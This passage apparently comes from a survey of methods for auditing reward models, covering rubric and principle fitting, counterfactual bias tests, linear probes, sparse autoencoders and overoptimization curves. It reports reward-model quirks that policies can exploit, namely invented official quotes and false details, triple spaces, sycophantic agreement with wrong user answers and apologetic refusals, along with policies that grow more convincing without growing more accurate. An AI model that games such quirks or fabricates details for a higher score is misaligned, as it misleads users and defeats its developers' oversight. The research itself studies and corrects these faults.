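For general users, rubrics fitted to the reward model reached about 76% accuracy on held-out pairs, while rubrics fitted directly to users' choices reached about 64%. The researchers suggest that the reward model smooths out noise in individual choices, which gives the search a clearer signal. They don't specify whether both figures measure agreement with the reward model or with users. A reward model is easier to agree with because, unlike people, it always scores the same answer the same way. Even if the rubrics fitted to the reward model do predict users' choices better, smoothing wouldn't remove a bias that many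 users share, so the 76% doesn't show that the labels measure the target.

A rubric describes the reward model, whereas Movva and colleagues' features describe the labels. Comparing the two can help locate a fault. If the rubric rewards flattery but the features show no preference for it in the labels, the reward model may have learned the wrong rule from sound labels. Both descriptions are incomplete, so a mismatch is a reason to investigate rather than proof.

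### Written principles and executable tests

Inverse Constitutional AI is an earlier method that also produces written rules, but it fits them to annotators' choices. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, look for a short list of principles c, which they call a constitution, that lets a language model M reproduce as many of the original choices as possible:

$$\arg\max_{c}\; \mathrm{agreement}\big(p_o,\, p_M(c)\big) \quad \text{subject to } |c| \le n$$

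Here p_o is the set of original choices, p_M(c) is the set of choices the model makes when it follows the principles, and n is the largest number of principles allowed. A language model reads individual pairs of answers, with the preferred answer marked, and proposes reasons for the choice. The algorithm groups similar reasons, takes one from each group, tests these on the data and keeps those that predict the most choices.

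Findeis and colleagues tested the method on artificial data whose rules they knew, such as preferring cats to dogs and lemon ice cream to raspberry. The resulting principles often closely matched the real rules. On human data, among pairs to which the principle applied, choosing the answer with a numbered list reproduced 73% of the choices in AlpacaEval, another preference dataset, and 72% in PRISM. Choosing the "overly lengthy" answer reproduced only about 57% of the choices in PRISM and LMArena, but that principle applied to nearly every pair.

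Movva and colleagues compared their method with an earlier one, Inverse Constitutional AI. After controlling for length, 43 of the 50 leading features from their method significantly predicted annotators' choices, compared with 28 of 50 from Inverse Constitutional AI. The earlier method also missed LMArena users' preference for unsafe answers. But 21 of its principles remained significant when the researchers combined both sets, so each method found things the other missed.

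*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, August 2026) uses a language model to propose surface patterns without seeing the labels. The model writes each pattern as a short piece of code that returns true or false, such as a test of whether a text exceeds a certain length. A computer can run the test on every example and get the same result each time, so no judge has to interpret a phrase such as "overly lengthy". *UNMASK* keeps a pattern only if it is associated with the labels in one part of the data and again in another.

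Ravuru and Srivastava ran this search on RewardBench 2. Among the safety questions, an answer's odds of being correct were 161 times as high if it contained an apologetic refusal. In the subset that tests whether answers stay on topic, most of the leading patterns concerned the length and formatting of the wrong answers. No pattern survived in the subset on following precise instructions. Ravuru and Srivastava point out that this subset may have no surface patterns, or their code may have been unable to express them.

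Even if the benchmark's designers were right to count refusals as correct, a reward model could raise its safety score by favoring apologetic wording, without learning to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The rise from 8.9% to 46.2% is good evidence that the reversed votes changed how the reward model treats refusals. To show that it became better at judging safety, the researchers would also need to test it on harmless requests that sound dangerous.

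### Deciding whether a rewarded feature is a fault

None of these methods shows that annotators chose an answer because of the feature. Suppose annotators care only about accuracy and choose the more accurate answer 80% of the time. If the answer with headings is more accurate in 60% of pairs, it will win 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 20% = 56% of comparisons. The answer without headings will win 44%, so headings will appear to raise the win rate by 12 points, even though the annotators don't care about them. Controlling for length wouldn't remove this effect.

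A correlation between a feature and the labels also doesn't establish that a model trained on those labels relies on the feature. In a dataset about whether one sentence contradicts another, Ravuru and Srivastava found a pattern that raised the odds of the contradiction label tenfold. Tests that edited the pattern out of the text showed that neither of the two models they trained on the data relied on it. They didn't run such tests for RewardBench 2. A model can still learn a correlation that played no part in annotators' decisions, so an undesirable feature that correlates with the labels deserves attention whatever caused the correlation.

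The descriptions can also be inaccurate. In Movva and colleagues' method, the average correlation between a feature's values and the judgments based on its description was 0.33. With 300 pairs, a correlation of about 0.18 passes their significance test, so a description can pass while matching its feature only loosely. Movva and colleagues recommend treating descriptions as a starting point and reading pairs with a range of feature values. For methods that write rubrics or principles, Findeis and colleagues warn that several lists may explain the same choices equally well. An analyst can run the search several times and give more weight to criteria that keep appearing.

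A description that sounds right may not predict anything. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, had people choose between movies and then showed them two summaries of their tastes. One summary used only their choices, and the other also used their corrections to the model's guesses about why they chose each movie. In one version of the experiment, with 151 participants, people clearly preferred the second summary, although the corrections hadn't improved predictions of their choices. Analysts should therefore test a description on held-out choices before relying on it, even if annotators say it fits them.

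A list of named dimensions may also miss much of how answers differ. Wojtowicz and colleagues had a language model name 15 dimensions on which chatbot answers differ, such as conciseness and emotional resonance. Together they captured only 6% of the variation in the answers' embeddings, compared with about 15–17% for similar lists describing movies, wines and moral dilemmas. Annotators may not care about most of the remaining variation, but some of it could matter to them.

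Each method can miss some gaps between the label and the target. If all the answers in a dataset sound equally confident, no analysis of the choices can reveal whether annotators prefer confidence. Movva and colleagues excluded questions with correct answers partly because embeddings are unlikely to record correctness, so their features can't show whether annotators reward false claims. UNMASK can't detect patterns of meaning that its short pieces of code can't express. ARGO and Inverse Constitutional AI depend on a judge that can recognize the attribute, and LLM judges have their own biases.

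Once analysts trust a description, they still have to compare it with the target, which takes judgment. For example, one of the LMArena pairs with the strongest values for the refusal feature began with a request for a fictional interview with a plane crash survivor who has apparently eaten the other passengers. One answer contained the scene, and the other was a refusal that cited the implied harmful acts. For a developer who wants the model to write dark fiction, the vote for the story is correct, and reversing it would introduce an error. Analysts should therefore read a sample of pairs, or have experts judge them, before changing labels in bulk.

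A rewarded feature can look like a fault even when the labels are right. Community Alignment shows a 34-point penalty for mentioning sustainability, probably because annotators rejected such answers as off topic. When a beginner asked how to build a website, for example, the rejected answer recommended a host that runs on renewable energy. Indifference to the environment is a less likely explanation, since 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically center or left.

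These labels may match the target well, but a reward model trained on them could still learn to penalize any mention of sustainability, even when someone asks how to cut their carbon footprint. An analyst has to test the reward model itself to find out whether this has happened.

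## Testing what a reward model responds to

An analyst can test whether a reward model penalizes every mention of sustainability by taking an answer about cutting a carbon footprint, rewriting it to present the same advice as a way to save money, and comparing the two scores. The two versions form a counterfactual pair, meaning two answers to the same prompt, edited to differ in only one attribute as far as possible.

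Simply comparing the average scores of existing answers with and without an attribute can give a badly wrong estimate of how a reward model responds to that attribute. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a dataset in which negative texts contain more typos. A reward model that penalizes typos and ignores sentiment would still score the negative texts lower on average.

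### Bias strength and a two-part criterion

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, define a reward model's bias strength toward an attribute A as the average score difference between the two versions of an answer:

$$B(A) = E\big[\,r(x, y_{\text{with } A}) - r(x, y_{\text{without } A})\,\big]$$

The average covers many prompts x and several pairs per prompt.

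A positive bias strength isn't necessarily a fault, since a good reward model should score an answer higher when it becomes more accurate. Wang and colleagues therefore also ask a judge to pick the better answer in each pair. J(A) is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the version with the attribute, counting ties as half. They call the attribute a bias if

$$B(A) > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad J(A) < 0.5$$

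The reward model favors the attribute, while the judge disfavors it. The judge was Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, so the study measured disagreement between two models. That disagreement doesn't establish whether an LLM judge can stand in for the target.

### An automatic search

Testing a suspected attribute is simple once the pairs exist. Wang and colleagues also automated the search for attributes that nobody suspects. They wrote 20 topics, such as Python debugging and dream interpretation, and had a language model write user prompts for each. The search then runs as follows:

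1. Propose. Six language models answer the prompts, and the reward model scores the answers. Another language model compares answers to the same prompt and names features that are more common in the high-scoring ones. Nobody tells it that the purpose is to find biases, because it might then list only well-known ones. After merging similar proposals, the system has 64 candidates.
2. Rewrite. A language model adds each candidate attribute to existing answers, with instructions to change nothing else and to leave any mistakes in place.
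3. Score. The reward model and the judge each compare the edited answers with the originals.
4. Select. The system keeps about 16 candidates, giving priority to those that no other candidate beats on both measures.
5. Vary. A language model writes four variations of each survivor, and the process returns to the second step.
6. Validate. After five rounds, the best candidates go through the same tests on unseen prompts, with rewriters from three companies. The researchers correct for the number of candidates tested, then remove duplicates and attributes that people wouldn't find undesirable.

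They applied the search to Skywork-V2-8B, which then led RewardBench 2, and found 17 candidates from seven of the 20 topics. In a final test on another set of unseen prompts, 10 of the 17 met both parts of the criterion. A result counted only if it held for at least two of the three rewriters.

The 17 candidates included ending a coding answer with "Hope this helps!" and claiming to have run a web search. Others are debatable. For example, some developers would want a model to suggest a mental health professional if a conspiracy theory is causing distress. An analyst should read the pairs before treating a candidate as a fault, even if it passes.

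A bias can also depend on the prompt. As a check on their method, Wang and colleagues measured seven formatting features. On a broad mix of prompts, the reward model favored only bold type. On requests for how-to guides, it also favored lists, which may be what those users want. A single average over all prompts would have hidden this difference.

### Triple spaces and invented details

The strangest attribute came from prompts asking for political opinions. One sampled answer contained a typo, so the first proposal was about spelling mistakes. Later rounds gradually changed that proposal.

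| Round | Attribute | Bias strength | Judge picks the version with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| 1 | Repeated words | −0.76 | 0% |
| 2 | Extra spaces between words | +0.91 | 22% |
| 3 | Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

The reward model penalized the first two attributes, so a method that proposed and tested attributes only once would have abandoned this line of search. Triple spaces also almost never appeared in the sampled answers, so the proposing step could not have found them directly. The figures come from small batches used during the search and are less precise than those from the final test. When the researchers tried triple spaces on their other topics, the effect appeared for most conversational prompts but not everywhere.

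The second case, which matters more, involved questions about plausible but made-up events. The search found that the reward model scored answers higher when they included short, unsourced quotations attributed to a named official. One user asked whether a video game update had secretly let console and PC players play together. The original answer said only that this could not be verified, and the edited one added an invented statement from the game's developer.

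Wang and colleagues suspected a broader bias, so they wrote a new attribute by hand that called for specific, subtly false details about the fictitious event. Adding such details raised the score by an average of 2.52 points, with a margin of error of 0.51. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 2.52-point lead predicts a 93% chance of winning, but the judge picked the version with the invented details in only 15.6% of pairs. Training a policy on this reward model would strongly encourage it to make things up. Wang and colleagues suggest that such rewards may help explain why the policies studied by Wen and colleagues became more convincing without becoming more accurate.

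The search can also produce too narrow a description of a bias. In this case, a developer who penalized only unsourced quotations would have left most of the problem in place.

The search probably missed other biases. To measure how much it misses, the researchers planted known biases in a reward model and checked whether the search's first step would propose them. The first step proposed them most often when only some of the sampled answers had the relevant attribute. Each setting had only 10 trials, so the success rates are imprecise.

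### When the rewriter changes too much

All these results depend on edits that change only one thing, which language models rarely manage. Reber and colleagues demonstrated the problem with an attribute that shouldn't affect the score, whether a movie review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to reviews that started with a vowel. One such review, with typos in 30% of its words, scored −7.6. When they asked GPT-4o to make it start with a consonant, it also corrected the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the two versions makes an opening vowel appear to lower the score by two points.

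The Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator (RATE) corrects for the rewriter's own effect on the score by rewriting the answer a second time. GPT-4o changed the corrected review so that it started with a vowel again. The typos stayed corrected and the score remained −5.6. Comparing the two rewritten versions gives an effect of zero, as it should, because both have been through the rewriter.

Let Re(y, 1) be a rewrite of answer y that has the attribute, and Re(y, 0) a rewrite that lacks it. Leaving out the prompt, the estimate for one answer is

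$$\delta = \begin{cases} r\big(\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,0),1)\big) - r\big(\mathrm{Re}(y,0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ has the attribute} \\ r\big(\mathrm{Re}(y,1)\big) - r\big(\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,1),0)\big) & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

The analyst averages δ over all the answers. Reber and colleagues prove that this average is correct under two assumptions: the rewriter's accidental changes don't depend on the direction of the edit, and their effect on the score doesn't depend on the attribute. The first assumption fails if the rewriter makes answers friendlier when it lengthens them but not when it shortens them. The second fails if the attribute is formality and typos lower the score more in formal answers than in casual ones.

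When the researchers added typos to more of the words, RATE's estimate for the opening vowel stayed near zero, while the estimates from single rewrites and simple averages moved further from zero. On several leading reward models, simple averages gave much larger effects for length than RATE did. Reber and colleagues suggest that the "length bias" found in earlier evaluations may be mainly an artifact of simple averaging. One reward model, designed to correct length bias and other faults in an earlier model, also showed less improvement under RATE than under simple averages.

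Wang and colleagues used a different safeguard, requiring results to hold across three rewriters from different companies. This removes the quirks of a single rewriter but not changes that all three tend to make, such as tidying up grammar. For most attributes they compared a rewritten answer with an untouched original, as in the misleading vowel comparison, so these shared changes could have affected their figures. Their quality checks are fairly reassuring, though. For 16 of the 17 attributes, the rewriters added the attribute at least 91.8% of the time, and a language model that graded the pairs usually gave them 9 or 10 out of 10 for changing nothing else. An analyst could combine the two safeguards cheaply, since rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost Reber and colleagues about $60.

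### Adding to one answer and removing from the other

In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) ask a language model what behavior explains why a reward model scored two answers differently. A rewriter then adds that behavior to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. If the explanation is right, the lower score should rise and the higher one should fall. A rewriter that improves every answer it edits would raise both scores, so that tendency alone could not make an explanation pass.

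In one example, a user asked why cattle can fly. The proposed explanation was that the better answer addressed the question directly before giving context. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" to the start of the weaker answer raised its score from 0.30 to 3.03. Moving the equivalent statement to the end of the stronger answer lowered its score from 7.06 to 5.75. Both results support the explanation, but the second is better evidence. The weaker answer had also suggested that cattle have wings, and the added sentence corrected this, so directness may account for only part of the 2.7-point rise.

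He and colleagues use the test results to train the explainer to prefer explanations that passed both edits over plausible ones that didn't. After this training, 38–48% of its explanations passed both, depending on the reward model and the explainer, compared with 35–38% for GPT-4o. These rates are modest, because an edit passes if the score moves in the right direction by any amount, and about a quarter of explanations would pass both if scores moved at random. An analyst should therefore rely on patterns that recur over many pairs rather than on the explanation for a single pair.

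The researchers identified six possible biases from 50 pairs scored by one reward model, including padding, prestigious-sounding language, repeating the user's own details back, and overly decisive wording. To correct such biases, they took ordinary preference data, added one of the behaviors to the rejected answer in each pair, and trained the reward model further on the result. This raised one model's score from 70.2% to 78.7% on RewardHackBench, a benchmark of answers that exploit reward models. An equal amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so most of the gain came from more training rather than from the added behaviors. The targeted pairs helped more on JudgeBiasBench, a second benchmark, where the same model rose from 69.0% to 74.5% and ordinary data accounted for only about one point of the gain.

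### Which biases persist

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models for five biases. Four were recent and ranked near the top, including the one Wang and colleagues studied. The fifth was an older model built on DeBERTa, a smaller kind of language model.

| Bias | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Compare short and long correct solutions to a math problem with the same wrong solution | The older model favored long solutions, while several newer ones penalized them |
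| Uncertainty | Add "I'm not entirely sure" to the correct answer | Accuracy fell by 22.6% on average |
| Position | Move the correct choice among positions A to D | Results shifted by 2–28% |
| Agreement with the user | Have the user suggest a wrong answer | The models favored the wrong answer in 24–63% of cases |
| Model style | Correlate scores with how typical each answer is of a particular language model | Correlations averaged about 0.1 but reached 0.2–0.4 for some language models |

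The length results suggest that developers have overcorrected. They curated the newer models' training data to remove a preference for long answers, and several of those models sometimes scored a concise wrong solution above a long correct one. An analyst who tests only for a preference for long answers would miss this.

The test of agreement included only questions that the reward model got right when the user made no suggestion. So when the model favored the user's wrong answer, the cause was the suggestion, not an inability to recognize the correct answer.

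The long solutions came from a single round of rewriting, so Reber and colleagues' warning applies to them. But the same language model wrote all the solutions, which should reduce differences in general style. The effect also ran in opposite directions in different reward models, which a simple artifact would not easily explain.

### What a linear probe adds

Besides changing answers and watching scores, an analyst with access to a reward model's weights can examine the numbers it computes. Just before it produces a score, a reward model represents the prompt and answer as a long list of numbers, h. A linear probe is a direction in the space of such lists that corresponds to an attribute.

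Fein and colleagues build one from counterfactual pairs. They average h over the answers with the attribute, average it over those without, subtract, and scale the result to length one:

$$p = \frac{\bar h_{\text{with}} - \bar h_{\text{without}}}{\lVert \bar h_{\text{with}} - \bar h_{\text{without}} \rVert}$$

To remove the attribute's influence, they subtract the part of h that lies along this direction before the model calculates the score:

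$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)\,p$$

Setting α to 1 removes all of h's component along p. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of the numbers in h, r = w · h, with fixed weights w. The subtraction then changes the score by −α(p · h)(w · p). If p · h is 3 for a long answer and 1 for a short one, and w · p is 0.5, the direction gives the long answer a one-point advantage, which full subtraction removes. If w · p is zero, the model represents length along that direction but doesn't use it in the score. A probe can therefore help distinguish attributes the model rewards from those it only detects.

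This correction worked for three of the five biases. It narrowed the length gap both in models that favored long solutions and in models that penalized them. It also reduced the penalty for uncertainty in all five models and the effect of position in three. After the correction, the models still tended to score a direct answer above a hedged one when they had ranked the answers correctly, but scored the hedged one higher when they had ranked the answers wrongly, which is what a developer would want. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 70.1% before the corrections and 69.3–70.1% after.

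The length probe also worked on new data. The researchers generated 64 answers to each of many new math problems and used the reward models to select the best one. The average correlation between score and length, ignoring direction, fell from 0.076 to 0.007, and the accuracy of the selected answers rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%.

Fein and colleagues found that a bias toward agreeing with the user was hard to correct. Removing its direction reduced agreement with wrong suggestions, but it also reduced agreement with correct ones or had other drawbacks. They also classed model style as hard to correct, because style is entangled with content. Even a removable direction can carry useful information. When they tried to improve how well stated confidence tracked correctness, fully subtracting the direction raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in one reward model but lowered it from 0.35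 to 0.13 in another. An analyst needs to test each model separately, using both biased cases and cases where the attribute should affect the reward.

### Sparse autoencoders on reward models

A probe captures everything that differs between the two sets of answers, including unintended changes. The sparse autoencoders that Movva and colleagues used on preference data can also split a reward model's internal numbers into features, some specific enough to name. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) used this method to find what makes reward models favor Markdown, the markup that produces headings, lists and bold type.

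The researchers generated 500 pairs of answers with the same words, one in Markdown and the other in plain text. For each autoencoder feature, they measured how much more active it was on the Markdown version. They ranked the features by the average difference divided by its variability, so a feature ranked high only if it responded consistently to formatting. They then switched off the top 10 features and computed the reward from the altered values. Most of the highest-ranked features were in the model's first few layers, and one responded to the double asterisks that mark bold type.

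The researchers tested six reward models on RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies the style of right and wrong answers.

| Pairs | Average accuracy before | Average accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Better formatting on the correct answer | 88.1% | 83.0% |
| Same formatting on both | 74.2% | 73.1% |
| Better formatting on the wrong answer | 46.2% | 53.5% |

The reward models had been getting some of the pairs in the first row right because of the formatting, and that advantage shrank, so the loss there is not a failure. If formatting had no influence, the first and last rows would be about equal. The gap between them narrowed only from about 42 points to about 30.

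Sun and colleagues also tried subtracting the average difference between Markdown and plain text without an autoencoder. Accuracy fell to between 48% and 60%, close to guessing, and they concluded that the autoencoder was necessary. The results of Fein and colleagues show that this conclusion is too broad. Sun and colleagues subtracted the same full vector from every answer at several layers, whether or not the answer had any formatting. Fein and colleagues removed only the part of each answer's representation that lay along the probe, and only at the last step, which did far less damage.

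Both methods begin with pairs that isolate a suspected attribute, so neither would have found triple spaces unless an analyst already suspected them. Wang and colleagues also searched autoencoder features for undesirable ones that raised the reward, but this worked less well than their search from outside the model. For now, looking inside a reward model is most useful after an outside test has found a bias. It can then help analysts learn whether the bias can be separated from useful signals and correct it without retraining. Sun and colleagues used sparse autoencoders that other researchers had trained on the underlying language model, and these reproduced the reward model's internal activations well only in its first 10 layers.

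### Labels, base model or poor fit

Bias in a reward model can come from the labels, the base model, or poor fit, so it doesn't prove that the labels are biased. The base model is the pretrained language model that developers turn into a reward model, and it may have already learned the bias from other text. Poor fit means that training on sound labels produced a rule the labels don't support. A developer who misidentifies the source may relabel the data or switch base models without removing the bias.

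Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the clearest evidence that the base model affects how a reward model scores answers. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. Earlier work had found a difference between two reward models that the same developer had trained on the same preference data. The one built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", while the one built on Meta's Llama gave them to variants of "Freedom".

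Across 10 leading reward models and 54 versions of the question, models built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement higher, and models built on Gemma ranked words about relationships higher. The differences were medium-sized. The same pattern appeared in the probabilities the Llama and Gemma language models gave these words before any reward training.

The researchers then trained their own reward models from small versions of Llama and Gemma, using identical data and settings. On a dataset of about 77,000 preferences, the gap between the two narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped shrinking. In separate runs with more data, the gap became smaller, but counteracting most of it took roughly 100,000 preferences. Reward models built on a third base, Qwen, still differed from the other two after 100,000 preferences. The base model may have more influence here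 than on everyday attributes such as length, because one-word answers are an unusual test and preference datasets may contain few comparisons that bear on love and freedom.

In another study, the bias appeared to come from the training data. Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, trained reward models from seven base models on Reddit discussions, using upvotes as the preference labels. They tested for bias by placing short statements such as "I am a woman." before otherwise identical answers. Before training, the base models had different preferences; for example, one strongly favored "white" over "hispanic" and another did the opposite. After training on the same data, their preferences converged, and all favored "I am a woman." over both "I am a man." and no statement. On legal advice, one model chose the answer with "I am a woman." over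 the identical answer without it 98.8% of the time.

The reward models converged from different starting points, which is good evidence that the data caused the pattern, but it doesn't show that Reddit users reward women's answers. Kumar and colleagues note that such statements aren't typical of preference data. Users may have upvoted comments that drew on personal experience, and the reward models may have extended that preference to any sentence beginning "I am". Reward models trained on machine-written answers in HH-RLHF instead scored answers highest when they had no such statement.

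The two studies are compatible if a reward model keeps the base model's tendencies except where the training data contain a strong, consistent signal that overrides them. Neither study tests this directly.

### Three tests that separate the causes

Analysts first check whether the raw labels show the same pattern. If annotators choose the longer of two equally useful answers 73% of the time, the labels account for a bias strength of about one point. If the reward model's bias strength is two points, training has exaggerated the preference or the base model has added to it. If the attribute almost never appears in the dataset, as is likely for triple spaces, annotators can't have expressed a preference about it.

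The second test is to retrain the reward model from another base model with the same labels and settings. If a quirk disappears or reverses, it probably came from the first base model. If it remains, it probably came from the labels, although base models learn from overlapping text and can share a quirk. Retraining with a different random seed, and with more data, helps identify poor fit, which tends to vary between runs or shrink as the data grow.

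Three of the reward models that Fein and colleagues studied allow a rough version of this test, because they came from one training pipeline but had different base models. They favored the user's wrong suggestion in 24%, 31% and 43% of cases. The model with the smallest base, 0.6 billion parameters compared with about 8 billion for the others, had the highest rate. The labels alone can't explain those differences. The comparison is imperfect because each model's rate covers only the questions it could otherwise answer.

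The third test is to give counterfactual pairs to new annotators, with the original instructions and an option to report no preference. This shows whether annotators favor the attribute itself or something that accompanies it, which the raw labels can't show. With 200 pairs per attribute, the share of annotators who choose the edited version has a margin of error of about seven percentage points.

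| Likely cause | Raw labels | Retraining from another base model | Fresh annotators on edited pairs | Remedy to try first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators favor the attribute | Show the pattern | Bias remains | Favor the attribute | Change the instructions and relabel |
| The attribute accompanies something they favor | Show the pattern | Bias usually remains | Don't favor it | Add pairs that break the link |
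| The base model | Show little or no pattern | Bias changes | Don't favor it | Change the base model or add preference data |
| Poor fit | Show little or no pattern | Bias varies, even between runs | Don't favor it | Add more varied data |

Kumar and colleagues tried the remedy in the second row. They made three copies of each training example and placed randomly chosen statements of identity before the answers, so that the statements no longer predicted which answer was better. The statements then affected accuracy much less, and accuracy on ordinary pairs fell only slightly.

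Several causes can act together, and only the first row involves labels that record an actual annotator preference. Even in that case, the attribute may be part of the target. If new annotators favor bold type in how-to guides, the developer still has to determine whether bold type helps readers, perhaps by timing people as they follow the instructions.

The raw labels already show the sustainability penalty. New annotators could compare edited answers to questions about building a website and about cutting a carbon footprint. If they reject the mention of sustainability only in the website answers, while the reward model penalizes it in both, the original labels were sound, but the dataset had too few prompts where sustainability was relevant. The developer should then keep them and collect new comparisons on such prompts.

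## Training on the label and tracing what goes wrong

Analysts can learn what a reward model favors by testing it on edited answers, without training a policy, but these tests cover only the attributes that someone suspects or a search turns up. Training a policy on the reward model searches much more widely and finds whatever answers score highest, including those that score higher than their quality warrants.

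Suppose one answer in 1,000 is useless but contains something that makes the reward model score it above all others. Such answers are too rare to noticeably affect held-out accuracy. But if a developer draws 16 answers to a prompt and keeps the highest-scoring one, they will keep one of these useless answers 1.6% of the time. If they draw 1,000 answers, this happens 63% of the time.

Random errors cause a milder version of this problem. If an answer's score is its worth plus an independent error, and both follow a bell curve, then

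$$E[\text{worth} \mid \text{score} = s] = s \times \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{worth})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{worth}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}$$

where worth and score are both distances from their averages. If the two variances are equal, an answer that scores four points above average is worth only two points more than average. Even so, higher-scoring answers are still better ones.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, point out that errors of this kind could never make answers worse as their scores rise, yet this happened in their experiments. They attribute it mainly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may learn to keep rewarding extra length, and the policy will keep lengthening its answers after the extra words have stopped helping. This is an instance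 of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being good once people optimize for it.

### Increasing optimization in steps

An analyst can use this effect as a test:

1. Set aside a reference measurement that plays no part in training, such as expert judgments or the results of running code.
2. Produce answers at several levels of optimization, from none to well beyond the planned level. The analyst can save copies of the policy during training, called checkpoints, or keep the best of 4, 16, 64 or more answers.
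3. At each level, measure answers to the same new prompts with both the reward model and the reference.
4. Plot the two results side by side and find where the score keeps rising but the reference does not.
5. Read answers from before and after that point to see what changed.

With six levels and 200 expert comparisons at each, the test takes 1,200 judgments. If the developer uses the reference to decide when to stop training, the reference becomes part of the optimization, so the final check needs cases that did not inform that decision.

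If the reference measure stops rising, the labels may be at fault, or the reward model may have learned them badly. To tell which, the analyst can have annotators compare the new answers under the original instructions.

| Reward model's score | New labels from the original process | Outside reference | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Improve | Improves | None found at this level |
| Rises | Level off or worsen | Levels off or worsens | The reward model no longer predicts the labels |
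| Rises | Improve | Levels off or worsens | The labels miss part of the target |

The approval of wrong answers that Wen and colleagues measured after training fits the last row, since approval rose while correctness barely changed.

### Best-of-n and the 2022 curves

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements of these curves. Their simpler method was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy generates n answers and the reward model selects the highest-scoring one. The policy doesn't change, but the selected answers follow a different distribution from its original outputs, and the KL divergence between the two measures the amount of optimization.

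The divergence has an exact formula if no two answers tie. Rank every answer the policy might write by its score, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. An ordinary answer is equally likely to have any rank u, while the best of n has rank u with density nuⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is therefore

$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\, du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

For n = 16, log 16 is about 2.77 and 15/16 is about 0.94, so the divergence is about 1.84 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

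Collecting enough human labels to draw the curves would have been expensive. The researchers instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard. It labeled pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized against the smaller models and checked the resulting answers with the gold model. With d as the square root of the divergence, the gold reward followed

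$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

for best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning respectively. The values of α and β differ between the two methods. Roughly, α describes how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β how strongly further optimization counteracts the gain. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β. The table uses invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25.

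| Answers to choose from (n) | Divergence | d | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The smaller model's own score would keep rising all the way down the table. A developer who stopped at n = 16 would see no sign of trouble, so the test should go beyond the planned level of optimization.

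Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it predicted their results up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models and more labels both reduced the loss. Reinforcement learning needed much more divergence than best-of-n sampling to reach the same gold reward, so analysts shouldn't use divergence to compare the two methods. The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model worked no better than stopping training early, though the researchers caution that this may depend on their training settings.

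The experiment is especially limited for studying proxy labels because the gold model supplied both the labels and the reference. The experiment could therefore reveal only the fault in the second row of the earlier table. If the gold model had scored longer answers higher without justification, they would have counted as real improvements. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup omits any mismatch between the labels and what people want.

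### What has changed since

Some newer methods train the policy directly on preference labels, without a separate reward model, but they have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's answers as the reference, and found that the 2022 formula for reinforcement learning also fit these methods. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline in this rate and may have made it worse. The reference was again a model, which may share annotators' tastes.

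More recent work connects the safe amount of optimization to the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that in an idealized setting the gain over the starting policy cannot exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here σ is the spread in the answers' true rewards, K is the divergence the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds roughly log(pM), further optimization can't increase the gain and may reduce it.

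With ten times as many comparisons, this rule allows only about 2.3 more nats of divergence, which in best-of-n sampling means choosing among about ten times as many answers. The gains are also small, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the square root of log M by only 40%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and three smaller reward models, choosing among up to 8,192 answers per prompt. The best gold reward grew with the number of comparisons about as predicted. For the smallest reward model, the square root of log M fit only slightly better than log M itself (R² of 0.992 against 0.990), but both fit far better than a straight line (0.571). The pattern held when random noise reversed 33.6% of the labels.

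This result is encouraging about random error but doesn't address systematic gaps, because the gold model was still treated as the truth. The researchers leave tests with human preferences and trained policies to future work. A developer can use the formula as a rough guide to how much optimization the data can support, but still needs an outside reference to check whether the data reflect the target.

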